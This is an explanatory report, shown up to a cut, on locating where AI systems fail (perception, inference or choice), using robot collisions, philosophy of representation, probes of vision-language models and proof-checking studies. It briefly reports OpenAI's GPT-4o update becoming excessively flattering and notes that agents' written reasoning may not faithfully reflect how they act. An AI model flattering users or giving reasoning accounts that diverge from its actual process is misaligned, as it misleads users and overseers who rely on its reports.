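# How to tell where an AI system went wrong: perception, inference or choice of action

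## The three places where a decision can go wrong

Failure attribution is the task of finding which part of an AI system, or which step in its work, caused a failure. The wrong action comes last and is the easiest to see, but the error may lie earlier, in how the system perceived its situation or in what it concluded from that. People sort one another's mistakes in the same way. A driver who ran a red light may have missed it, misjudged when it would change, or knowingly gone through it because she was late.

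Suppose a knee-high delivery robot is rolling along a pavement towards a person who has crouched to tie a shoelace. The person stands up and steps back, and the robot drives into them. A bystander's video would look the same under each of the following explanations.

The robot's software may have mistaken the person for a bag. Bags do not step backwards, so the software planned a path close by and kept to it. In that case, the object detector needs fixing, perhaps by training it on more images of crouching people or adding a heat sensor to distinguish people from luggage.

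The software may instead have detected the person but predicted that they would stay still. Engineers would then have to improve the part that predicts movement, for instance by training it on recordings of people getting up, or by making the robot allow for several possible movements instead of only the most likely one. A better detector would not help, because the software had already detected the person.

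The robot's software may also have detected the person, predicted that they would step backwards and be hit, and driven on because its settings penalized a late delivery more than bumping into someone. Better detection or forecasting would not make this robot safer. Its makers would have to change how it weighs contact against delay, or forbid contact outright.

A repair in the wrong place can hide the fault. If engineers had made the first robot keep well clear of bags, it would have spared this person. But it would also slow down for every rubbish sack, and it would still mistake people for bags. That mistake would matter again wherever the software treats the two differently, such as when it gives way at a crossing.

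Real delivery robots do hit things. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reported a lawsuit over a robot that allegedly struck and injured a woman repeatedly. Two collisions in Tallinn, Estonia, are closer to the invented case because the robots' maker, Starship Technologies, explained them so differently. In autumn 2026, one of its robots entered a crosswalk against the light and a bus braked hard, injuring nine passengers, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*. The company's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, suggested that the robot had misread its surroundings, saying that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system and that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from where the robot stood.

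The older collision involved a car and a robot that was crossing on a green light. In Delfi's *Kristiines põrkasid kokku pakirobot ja auto, seaduse järgi oli robotil eesõigus*, a Starship executive said that the sensor had detected the car and that the robot drove on because it had right of way. This statement fits two readings. The robot may have recognised the danger and continued anyway, or its software may have expected the car to yield, as the law required. In the second case, the forecast was wrong, but the decision to proceed was reasonable given that forecast. The explanations for both collisions come from the company, and a spokesman's brief statement seldom settles where the error lay.

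### What each stage does

Here, a *stage* is a role in a decision, whether or not a separate component fills it. *Representation* is what the system takes the situation to be, rightly or wrongly. *Inference* is the step from that representation to a conclusion, such as a prediction or a judgement of what would be best. *Choice* is selecting an action based on that conclusion and the system's goals. *Execution* comes after these three and means carrying out the chosen action. If a robot's software chooses to brake but its wheels slide on wet leaves, the failure is in execution.

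One can write the whole sequence as a chain:

situation → sensor readings → representation → conclusion → chosen action → movement

The rule for locating an error is to judge each step by its input. The robot that mistook a person for a bag concluded that the object would stay put. That conclusion was false of the person, but it followed from the robot's representation of the object as a bag, so the inference was sound and the only error was in perception. Without this rule, an early mistake would be counted again at each later step, and almost any failure would seem to involve all three.

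Inference and choice are hard to separate when the conclusion is itself a judgement about which action is best. If the software ranked braking first but the robot drove on, the error is in choice. If the ranking was wrong, the error could be of either kind. The software may have misjudged the consequences of driving on, which is an error of inference. Or it may have judged them correctly but given injury too little weight, which is an error of choice because the weights express the system's goals.

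An error at the start of the chain can come from *missing evidence*, where information the task needed never reached the system, or from *misrepresentation*, where the information did reach the system but it still represented the situation wrongly. For the crouching person, we can distinguish the two by asking whether a bag in the same place would have produced identical sensor readings. If so, no software could have told the person from a bag from those readings, and the robot needs another sensor or a better viewpoint. If the camera image plainly contained a face and the detector still returned "bag", a new camera would not fix the error.

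*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), a history and defence of one family of robot designs, has an example of missing evidence and one of misrepresentation. In the first, a robot that steers by ultrasound can run into an obstacle whose surface reflects the sound like a mirror, because the readings don't indicate that anything is there. In the second, the sonar showed a wall a moment ago and now shows nothing. A robot that keeps no memory treats the way as clear, although the wall is probably still there. This counts as misrepresentation because the robot received the evidence but was designed not to keep it.

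Starship's explanation of the bus collision includes both missing and misread evidence. Besides the billboard and the signals that lined up, Aaviksoo cited a light sensor that did not work properly, according to El Cronista. A broken sensor would mean the software never received the evidence, while a confusing billboard suggests it received the evidence and misread it. Aaviksoo added that the absence of approaching vehicles may have influenced the robot's decision to cross, so inference and choice of action may also have played a part.

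This division applies to a robot whether or not it has beliefs or intentions as people do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a similar division into observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. It treats the categories as analytical tools for forming hypotheses about a failure, without assuming human-like cognition. Likewise, saying that the robot "took" a person for a bag describes what its software computed and how that shaped its movement.

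### Separate programs, single networks and written reasoning

How easily an engineer can inspect each stage depends on how the system was built. Gat recounts that the dominant view in AI in the mid-1980s was that a mobile robot needed three separate parts, an arrangement known as *sense-plan-act*. A sensing system turned raw sonar or camera data into a world model, a stored description of the surroundings. A planner used the world model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system turned the plan into actions. Information flowed only in that direction. After a crash, an engineer could in principle open the robot's world model and check whether it contained a person or a bag.

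The design lost favour for reasons that also complicate diagnosis. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. And when one step had an unexpected result, the robot still carried out the remaining steps, even though they no longer suited the circumstances. Gat reports that this was called "running researcher syndrome", after the people who had to chase a robot to press its emergency stop. In such cases, the world model may have been right when the sensing system built it but wrong by the time the robot acted on it. Whether the model was wrong therefore depends on which moment we consider, and to explain a collision we need to consider the moment when the robot acted.

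Engineers of automated cars kept the separate parts and divided them more finely. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which perception software detects and classifies objects, prediction software forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, planning software draws up a path for the car, and control software converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) again has three parts, See, Think and Act, but draws the boundaries differently. It puts the robot's overall estimate of where it is and what surrounds it under Think, and the planning of its exact motion under Act.

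| Stage | Sense-plan-act, in Gat | Driving pipeline, in Nebot and Berrio Perez | See-Think-Act, in Gammelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Sensing system | Perception, mapping and localization | See, and the state estimate in Think |
| Inference | Planner | Prediction | Reasoning in Think |
| Choice | Planner | Planning | Decision-making in Think, detailed motion in Act |
| Execution | Execution system | Control | Feedback control in Act |

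The match is rough, but it shows that a system can be split into separate programs without separating the stages. A sense-plan-act planner both made the forecast and chose the action, so an engineer who knew the planner was at fault still wouldn't know whether the robot had misjudged the person's movement or accepted the collision. A driving pipeline makes this easier to determine because it outputs the forecast separately, and an engineer can check it.

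Modern robots also run their parts at different speeds. In a drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an example, object detection runs at about 30 cycles a second, the path planner at about 10 and the flight controller at about 200, while the three-dimensional map updates about twice a second. The planner may therefore combine a fresh detection with a map nearly half a second old. An investigator who wants to know what the drone represented when it hit a branch has to find out which version of each output the planner was using.

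An *end-to-end system* is a single network trained to go from sensor input to action, without separately built stages. Training adjusts the whole network, so an error in steering also leads to changes in the layers that process the camera image. Nebot and Berrio Perez cite Tesla's driving software as the leading example. Version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. In the pure form of this design, no part outputs a label such as "person" or "bag", so there is no label to check after a crash. Nebot and Berrio Perez list simpler debugging among the advantages of the older pipeline, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) likewise calls tracing a failure to one module "considerably more tractable" in a modular system.

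However, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes the term "end-to-end" as overloaded, because many systems that carry the label keep internal structure and are end-to-end only in the sense that their makers train the parts together around the final driving behaviour. Some of these systems still have intermediate outputs that an engineer can read. Gammelli and colleagues argue that even where one network blurs the boundaries, the functional roles remain, since a robot must still perceive, reason and act in order to work. That supports treating a stage as a role, but it does not guarantee that every error inside a network belongs to exactly one role. Some critics reject the division into stages itself. Among them is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985) divides a robot by tasks such as avoiding objects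 and exploring.

Language-model agents are a third kind of system. Each consists of a language model, tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and *scaffolding*, the ordinary code that connects them. The scaffolding combines the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and any earlier tool results into one text. The model reads this text, often writes out its reasoning (its *chain of thought*), and then requests an action, such as running a program. The scaffolding carries out the action and adds the result to the text. This repeats until the task ends.

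Ezell and colleagues illustrate the possible errors with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. It may overlook part of the existing code and plan to build a duplicate, which is a failure of representation. It may decide to build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists, which is a failure of choice. Or it may choose well but leave out the error handling as it writes the program, which is a failure of execution. The assistant may also misunderstand what a subscription involves and so never write the code that bills customers each month. This error is harder to classify, because the assistant may have represented the product wrongly, or it may have had the facts and failed to work out that monthly customers need monthly bills.

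Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent's scaffolding can cut off a program's output, so that the model never receives all the error messages and fails to fix the bug. But an agent also gathers much of its evidence itself. If the coding assistant overlooked the existing code because it never opened the file, the evidence is missing because of an earlier choice, and an investigator would look at the step where the assistant decided what to read.

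The chain of thought can help locate an error because it may contain a false assumption or a bad plan in plain words. A robot's camera network produces no comparable record. But Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning is not always faithful to the process that produced the action. If the agent describes a file correctly, that is evidence, but not proof, that it represented the file correctly.

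### Location, cause and responsibility

People who ask what went wrong may want to know at which stage the error occurred, what caused it, or who is responsible. These questions are easy to confuse because an answer such as "a software fault" can be given to all three. This report addresses the first.

The robot that mistook a person for a bag made an error of representation. The cause might be a training set with few crouching people, careless image labels, or a camera mounted too low, any of which would produce the same error. One cause can also lead to errors at two stages. For example, a network trained only on footage of empty suburban pavements may both misclassify people and misjudge how they move. Locating an error therefore narrows the search for its cause but doesn't finish it, and the cause can remain uncertain even when the misbehaviour is obvious. In April 2025 OpenAI released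 an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues cite the company's tentative explanation that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

While Starship was still investigating the Tallinn bus collision, Aaviksoo said that the improvements would be mainly in software, according to ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*. That statement leaves the same gap, because software does the detecting, the forecasting and the choosing, and the fault could have been in any of them.

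Who pays for an accident is a separate question from where the system went wrong. A board member of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau told ERR News that passengers who fall when a bus brakes can claim from the bus's insurer regardless of who caused the accident. What each party should have done is determined only afterwards, and if a robot or its operator turns out to have caused the collision, the insurer may seek the money back from the robot's owner. In Chicago, Serve Robotics agreed to pay for repairs to a bus shelter after its delivery robot smashed through the glass, though the company was still working out how the crash had happened, according to CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*.

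## Errors of representation

The delivery robot's label "bag" was mistaken when a crouching person caused it. Rain or a burst pipe can cause a puddle, but neither makes the puddle mistaken. A state therefore needs more than a cause to be right or wrong. It must also be about something, and philosophers disagree over what makes a state about something.

The simplest proposal, that a state represents whatever causes it, fails because it would make error impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. If the "cat" state represented everything that caused it, it would mean "cat or crumpled paper" and would be correct about the paper. Likewise, the robot's label would mean "bag or crouching person", and its detector could never misclassify anyone.

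Teleological theories avoid this by appealing to functions. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it, which is why hearts exist. Similarly, a representation can fail to perform its function. Many defenders of these theories hold that functions can come from learning as well as evolution, but they disagree about how a function determines what a state means.

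### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past its eyes, and in its natural habitat these are usually food. Suppose a pellet rolls past and the frog snaps at it. If the state in its visual system means "fly", the frog misperceived the pellet, and its policy of snapping at flies was sound. If the state means "small, dark, moving thing", the frog perceived the pellet correctly and followed a policy that usually feeds it but failed here. The brain activity and the movement are the same either way, so we have to settle what the state means before we can say at which stage the frog went wrong.

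On Fred Dretske's account, one event indicates another if, under suitable background conditions, the first never happens without the second, as with a doorbell that rings only when someone is at the door. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that thing. Dretske saw that certain ocean bacteria pose a problem for this account. They contain tiny magnets that lead them down towards mud without oxygen, and a bar magnet held nearby can lure them upwards to their death. The magnets then misrepresent the mud's direction if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but they work correctly if their function is to indicate magnetic north, because the bar magnet has changed the local field.

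The frog raises the same difficulty, so Dretske's basic account doesn't clearly settle whether the frog is wrong about the pellet. In 1986 he added a requirement that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. A creature that can learn to recognise flies by sight, sound and smell has a state tied to flies rather than to any one cue. But a frog with a single inborn way of detecting prey would not determinately represent either flies or dark specks, so it could not be wrong about either. Dretske later dropped the requirement as a condition on having content at all, which reopened the question for inborn senses.

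Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the animal that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system survived over generations because it fed frogs, which it did only when there was food where they snapped. On her view, the state therefore means "frog food", and the frog misperceives the pellet. Critics object that an infected fly, or a fly with a crow beside it, did not help earlier frogs either, so by the same reasoning the state might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

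Karen Neander looks instead at the part that produces the state. Evolution can only have selected a visual system for responding to things the system can detect, and a frog's eyes do not detect nutrients. The state therefore means roughly "small, dark, moving thing", and the frog perceives the pellet correctly. A frog can still misperceive on Neander's account. For example, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, misperceives when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark in the right way.

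A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski sharpens the disagreement between Millikan and Neander. He imagines colour-blind animals, the kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, and so escape predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "fewer predators this way", because only avoiding predators helped the kimu survive. On Neander's theory, it means "red". If someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would walk towards it. Millikan would say that the state misrepresents the flag's location as safer, whereas Neander would say that the kimu perceive the flag accurately and the perception leads to a disastrous action.

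Jerry Fodor objected that functions cannot decide such cases. If flies and small, dark, moving things always occur together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one is just as useful as snapping at the other, and we can describe the frog's detector as having either function. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts both pump and thump, but only pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is a function of the heart. It answers part of Fodor's objection but does not settle the frog's case, where both properties played a causal role. The frog caught its prey by responding to small, dark, moving things, and the prey's nutrients kept it alive.

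Millikan and Neander each add a rule for choosing between the candidate contents, and their rules lead to opposite conclusions. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have worked on the problem. Daniel Dennett and David Papineau accept that the content of very simple states may be indeterminate. If they are right, there is no answer to whether the frog erred in perception or in policy.

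Engineers can often identify an error of representation because they decide what a component is for. A detector built to tell people from luggage is wrong when it outputs "bag" for a person. This approach does not help much with a state deep inside a trained network, because no one designed that state for a particular purpose.

### Testing what a network represents

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding (2023) turned these ideas into tests for neural networks. Her example is a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Checking this requires knowing what it would mean for the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes a sentence) to represent a part of speech.

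Harding proposes three conditions for a network's activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, later processing must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. She stipulates the task instead of deriving it from the network's history, so her tests do not settle the dispute about the frog. She notes that followers of an approach like Neander's will usually deny that misleading surroundings, such as a pellet in place of a fly, cause misrepresentation.

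Researchers test whether a network's activations carry information about a property by training a *probe*, a simple model that predicts the property from the activations. Suppose the property is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They run many sentences through the network and record its activations at one layer. They label each record with the correct answer and train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone, leaving the network unchanged. Then they test the probe on new sentences. If it predicts the labels well, the activations carry information about the subject's grammatical number.

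The probe's score also sets a lower bound on how much information there is. Write *Z* for the property and *h* for the activations. The information that they share is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If singular and plural are equally common, the initial uncertainty is one bit. A probe with an average error of 0.2 bits would therefore show that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

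However, a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. The probe is a separate program that reads the activations in its own way, and the network's later layers may read them differently or not at all. The network may therefore give a wrong answer even when a probe finds the correct information in its activations.

Researchers test whether a model uses information in its activations by editing the activations and observing the output. One such edit, which Harding calls *ablation*, makes the activations less informative about one property while preserving information about others. Suppose a model must complete "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the edit instead produces 99% "was" and 1% "were", the model still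 gets the number right, so the edit has probably disturbed something else.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher instead edits the activations to carry the correct value and checks whether the output improves. In the waltz example, this means marking "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then judges the sentence more likely to be grammatical, it had the part of speech wrong. If the activations already marked "waltzes" as a noun, the error lies elsewhere.

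In practice, no edit changes only one property, because the same activations carry information about many, and researchers can only check the ones they think of. Harding therefore treats her conditions as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the need for her third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The correcting edit is still useful for attributing failures, whether or not the third condition belongs in a definition of representation.

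An earlier case is Othello-GPT, a language model trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses it to illustrate how probing works. The board has a definite state at every turn, so a probe's reading of each square is either right or wrong. To test whether the network uses this representation, researchers change the colour of one disc in its activations and check whether the predicted moves now fit the altered board. If the network predicts an illegal move, editing its activations to match the true board can show whether it had the board wrong or failed to apply the rules to the right board.

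### Vision-language models that do not use what they encode

A vision-language model answers questions about images. It usually consists of an image encoder that turns the image into numerical features, a projection layer that converts these features into a form the language model can process, and the language model that writes the answer. When the answer is wrong, a probe can test whether the encoder captured the information needed to answer the question.

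*Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on very simple questions, such as whether two circles overlap. The models often failed when the gap between shapes was small, even though probes of two common encoders found enough information to answer. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared each model's answers with a direct readout of its own encoder on six visual tasks, including judging depth and finding the same point in two images. The readout did far better, while the full models often fell to nearly chance level.

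Fu and colleagues then tested three explanations. The first was that visual information degrades as it passes through the model, but probes of every layer were about as accurate as probes of the encoder. The second was that the prompt was badly worded, but automatically tuned prompts helped only a little. The third, which they favoured, was that the language model does not use the visual information well. When they trained the encoder, the projection layer and the language model separately, training the language model helped most. This is weaker evidence than the probes, because the part that benefits most from training is not necessarily the part at fault.

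These findings rule out missing evidence and a poor encoder as the main cause of the failures. The fault lies after the encoder, but it could still be an error of representation rather than of reasoning. By Harding's second condition, information counts as a representation for the task only if later processing uses it. The encoder may have captured the matching point without the system as a whole representing the two points as matching.

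*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shows that even similar models can lose visual information at different stages. The test images came from Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. For BLIP-2, probes scored 98% at the encoder and 99% after the projection layer, but 58% at the response stage, and the model's written answers scored 38%. For InstructBLIP, the probe still scored 95% at the response stage, while the written answers scored 70%. BLIP-2 seems to lose most of the information inside its language model, whereas InstructBLIP seems to keep it until the response stage but leave some of it out of its written answers.

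The same work also found a possible genuine perceptual error. The image encoders captured little about how objects were arranged, and the models did worse on spatial questions as a result. A poor probe result is harder to interpret than a good one, however. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 encoders and compared each score with those of 1,000 probes trained on shuffled answers. It cautions that a score near the shuffled level shows only that this kind of probe recovered little. The probe used averaged features, so the information could have been present in another form. Even truly weak features need not cause a wrong answer. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that the language model in three systems could largely make up for them.

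A probe's success is stronger evidence when the same probe fails elsewhere in the model. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested whether models could judge the slant of a surface from its texture. In the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a probe predicted the slant almost perfectly from the first processing layer onwards, with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The same probe scored 0.03 on the features before that layer. The encoder had therefore computed the slant, since the probe could not extract it from just any features. The model still answered badly until the researchers trained it on the task, which again places the fault after the encoder.

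None of these comparisons edits the model to test use. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, did. Each question in this study showed two images and asked which of four marked places in the second corresponded to a marked place in the first, so guessing would score 25%. Some questions used exact copies of invented shapes. Others used the same point in two views of one scene, or the matching part of two different objects of the same kind. Zhang placed one probe at the position where the model produces its answer, so that the probe had access only to what the model itself had there. A further readout compared the relevant image regions directly. For the model Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were:

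| Task | Model's answers | Probe at the answer position | Further gain from reading image regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of shapes | 41% | 64% | 36 points |
| Same point, two views of a scene | 77% | 80% | 6 points |
| Matching part, two different objects | 44% | 43% | 16 points |

The readout of image regions has an unfair advantage because the researcher specifies the regions' locations. It scores 100% on exact copies, but this reveals little about the model because the two regions are identical pixel for pixel. The gap between 41% and 64% is more informative. It was still 21 points after Zhang corrected for preferences for certain answer letters, so a simple preference of that kind does not explain it.

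Zhang then edited the activations that the probe had read. Removing the signal, or making it two or four times stronger, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, no more than random edits of the same size. The model therefore did not use this signal at that layer. Other edits at the same layer did change some answers, so the layer did affect the output. The edits to the signal also made no difference on the two-view task, where most of the model's answers were correct, so the model reached those answers some other way. The probe result alone could have been mistaken for an explanation of the model's success.

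With exact copies, the model compares the shapes and the result reaches the answer position, but the answer does not depend on it, so the error comes after perception. A test with familiar shapes supports this reading. The model could name the marked shape and find the letter beside a named shape. Its accuracy on those two steps implied a score of about 82% when it had to do both at once, but it scored 63%.

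With different objects, the model fails earlier. The language model's image features contain information about which parts match, but the model compares them only weakly, and the result does not reach the answer position. Zhang traced the comparison to a small set of attention heads, units that let one part of the input draw on another. Training only these heads, which hold 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points. This failure can be classed as perception or inference, depending on whether matching two parts counts as seeing or as drawing a conclusion from what each image shows, but the repair is the same either way.

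Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, highlighted the image regions that the model's deeper layers already attended to. This improved accuracy in four families of models without any training, which also suggests that the models had found the relevant evidence but made too little use of it.

There is evidence that training a model to control a robot can weaken its depth information. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) compared a vision-language model with a version trained further to control a robot arm. Probes recovered depth less accurately from the robot version at all 36 layers, with the largest losses in the final layers, where they had recovered depth most accurately from the original model. A robot that misjudges distance after such training may have a perceptual fault that the original model lacked. But the result does not show that this loss causes the robot's failures,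 since the robot may need less depth information to act than a probe needs to reconstruct the scene.

### Inferring blind spots from behaviour

Probes and edits require access to a network's activations. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a Generative Error Model meant to find errors of representation from actions alone. The model applies to software, robots and people. It aims to distinguish errors caused by *blind spots*, features of the situation that the actor cannot observe, from errors with other causes.

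The model describes how an action comes about. The true situation is a list of features, such as an object's position and colour. A blind spot hides some of them, and the actor fills the gap with an assumption. It then takes the best action for the situation as it imagines it, except that with some probability, the *execution noise*, it acts at random. Given a record of situations, actions and errors, the method works backwards with Bayes' rule:

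P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) P(η) ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, b, η)

Here *b* is the set of blind spots, *η* the level of noise, *D* the whole record, and *aᵢ* the action taken in true situation *sᵢ*. A set of blind spots becomes more probable if it would lead to the mistakes in the record. Mistakes that always involve the same feature suggest a blind spot, while scattered mistakes suggest noise.

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it could not detect colour and treated everything as green. It also acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 recorded actions, the method assigned a 70% probability to the correct answer, that colour was the agent's only blind spot. It was less accurate about the rate of random actions, which it estimated as most likely 40%. Estimating this rate still helped, because when the agent acted at random 30% of the time, a version that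 assumed almost no randomness attributed the extra mistakes to blind spots that did not exist.

In the other experiment, human participants had two minutes to memorise three recipes and then prepared 25 dishes in a mock kitchen where they could not tell the salt from the sugar. About 24% of their actions were wrong, and fewer than a third of these errors came from confusing the salt and sugar. The method identified the exact pair of blind spots about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing, but it would still mislead an investigator more often than not.

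The method also requires the observer to know in advance the true situation, which actions are acceptable in it, the best policy and when errors occurred. The list of features must include the one the actor cannot observe. If nobody had listed the positions of the salt and sugar, the method could not have found the confusion.

The most demanding assumption is that the actor, apart from random slips, follows the best policy for the situation as it perceives it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also want to separate blind spots from faulty policies, but their model does not separately represent a policy that is consistently wrong. Suppose an agent could detect colour perfectly but had learned to collect red objects too. It would behave exactly like the colour-blind agent, so the method would report a blind spot even though the fault lay in the policy, as with the frog and the pellet.

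Even when the method finds a real blind spot, it does not show whether the evidence was missing or misread. A robot whose camera recorded the colour but whose software discarded it could make the same mistakes as the simulated agent, which never received the colour.

Other methods make the opposite assumption. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) infers people's goals from their actions, including mistaken ones, and allows for poor planning and for slips such as dropping a block. It assumes that the actor and the observer share a model of the environment. If the actor's model were wrong, the method would have to attribute the resulting mistakes to a different goal, a bad plan or a slip.

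## Errors of inference

An inferential error is a conclusion that the system's own representation of the situation does not support. If a delivery robot mistakes a person tying a shoelace for a bag and predicts that the "bag" will stay put, it has not made an inferential error, because the false prediction follows from the label. It would make one if it correctly detected the person but predicted that they would never stand up.

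A sound inference can also lead from true premises to a false conclusion, because most evidence supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Suppose the robot is waiting at a blind corner, where a bicycle comes round during 20% of waits. Its microphone picks up a bell from 90% of the bicycles, and it mistakes some other noise for a bell in 5% of the waits without one. This time it picks up nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a bicycle is

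P(bicycle | no bell) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

Suppose the software makes the best use of its evidence and concludes that no bicycle is coming, but then one comes round the corner. The conclusion was false, but the software did not make an inferential error. It would have made one if it had put the probability of a bicycle at 40%, even though a bicycle did come, because its evidence supported a lower probability.

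One unlucky wait cannot show whether the software reasons well, but a long record can help. A bicycle should appear in about one of every 39 silent waits. If one appeared in one of every ten, something would be wrong, though not necessarily the calculation. The microphone might be missing more bells than the software assumes, which would make a premise false. Whether a one-in-39 chance is low enough for the car to proceed is a question about choice of action.

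### Seeing or concluding

Someone who glimpses handlebars moving above a hedge may say "that is a bicycle". If it turns out to be an electric scooter, she may have misperceived it, or she may have seen the handlebars correctly and drawn a hasty conclusion.

In his 1903 Harvard lectures, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that there is no sharp line between perceptual judgement and *abduction*, the step of forming a hypothesis that would explain what we observe. Like a hypothesis, a perceptual judgement such as "that is a bicycle" goes beyond what reaches the eye. One of his examples was an outline drawing of a flight of steps, which we first see from above and then suddenly from below. The lines on the paper stay the same, so what we see must include an interpretation of them.

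Peirce nevertheless kept one difference between perceptual judgements and hypotheses. He called perceptual judgements "absolutely beyond criticism", because to criticise someone's reasoning is to say that she ought to have reasoned differently, which makes sense only if she had some control over it. We can hold back a hypothesis while we look for more evidence, but we cannot decide how a drawing looks at first glance. A perceptual judgement can therefore be false without being badly reasoned.

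An image classifier's label resembles a perceptual judgement in that the network computes "bicycle" from the pixels without explicit premises. An investigator can show that the label is false but has no argument to check. It makes sense to count a wrong label as a misrepresentation, even if the computation behind it works somewhat like forming a hypothesis. Once other software combines the label with further information, the investigator has premises to examine. If a program keeps the label "bicycle" for an object that it has also measured at 120 km/h, it has made an error of inference.

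The boundary between errors of perception and errors of inference shifts as investigators learn to read more of a network's intermediate results. If researchers could read what Zhang's vision-language models compute about two image parts before matching them, they could check whether the match follows from those results. An error that looked perceptual might then turn out to be inferential.

### Checking a conclusion against its premises

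One way to test inference is to take perception out of the task. An engineer could tell the system in words that a person is crouching two metres ahead and the robot is moving towards them, then ask what might happen next. If the system still predicts that the person will stay down, its inference is faulty. If it now answers well, the original fault was probably in perception. A good answer is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the engineer has already picked out what matters, and a model may handle a written sentence differently from the same information in an image.

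Some systems keep their premises in a form that an investigator can inspect. In *SpatialClaw*, Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) built an agent that answers questions about space by writing short programs. Separate tools measure depth and outline objects, and the programs calculate with those measurements. They had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sort 1,000 of the agent's failures into 11 categories. Geometric errors were a leading cause. The agent often mishandled coordinates, distances or angles even when the measurements were sound. Perceptual errors were a notable but secondary cause. These results depend on Gemini's judgment. It worked from the agent's reasoning trace and the correct answer, so it could have mistaken a wrong measurement for a sound one if the trace showed no sign of the error.

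In formal logic, a program can check whether an inference is valid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models to write proofs in which each inference cites at most five earlier statements. A checker confirms that the cited statements are available at that point in the proof. It then searches for a case in which all of them are true and the new conclusion is false, which would make the inference invalid. In one proof, GPT-5.2 concluded A15 from "A16 or A15". This inference is invalid because A16 could be true while A15 is false.

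Arkoudas and Batzoglou then went through the proofs written by nine leading models, took one invalid inference from each proof that contained one, and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 inferences and on average rated the question as trivial or easy. They also supplied correct counterexamples, so they were probably not just rejecting everything, which would also have scored 100% because the right answer was always "no".

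These models could evaluate the inferences in isolation but still made them while writing a long proof, so teaching them the rules of logic would probably not help much. Some of the errors may not even be inferential. Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10", which is a classic fallacy. The premise listed just before that one was "if not A4 then not A10", which would have justified the conclusion. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that the model may have confused the two. If so, it reasoned correctly from a premise it had misread. They add that such mix-ups do not easily explain other cases, such as deriving a contradiction from A6 and "not A7".

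### Finding the first wrong step

Most written reasoning is in ordinary language, which a logic checker cannot process, so researchers ask experts or other models to find the first wrong step. Later steps are harder to judge because they may follow validly from a wrong result.

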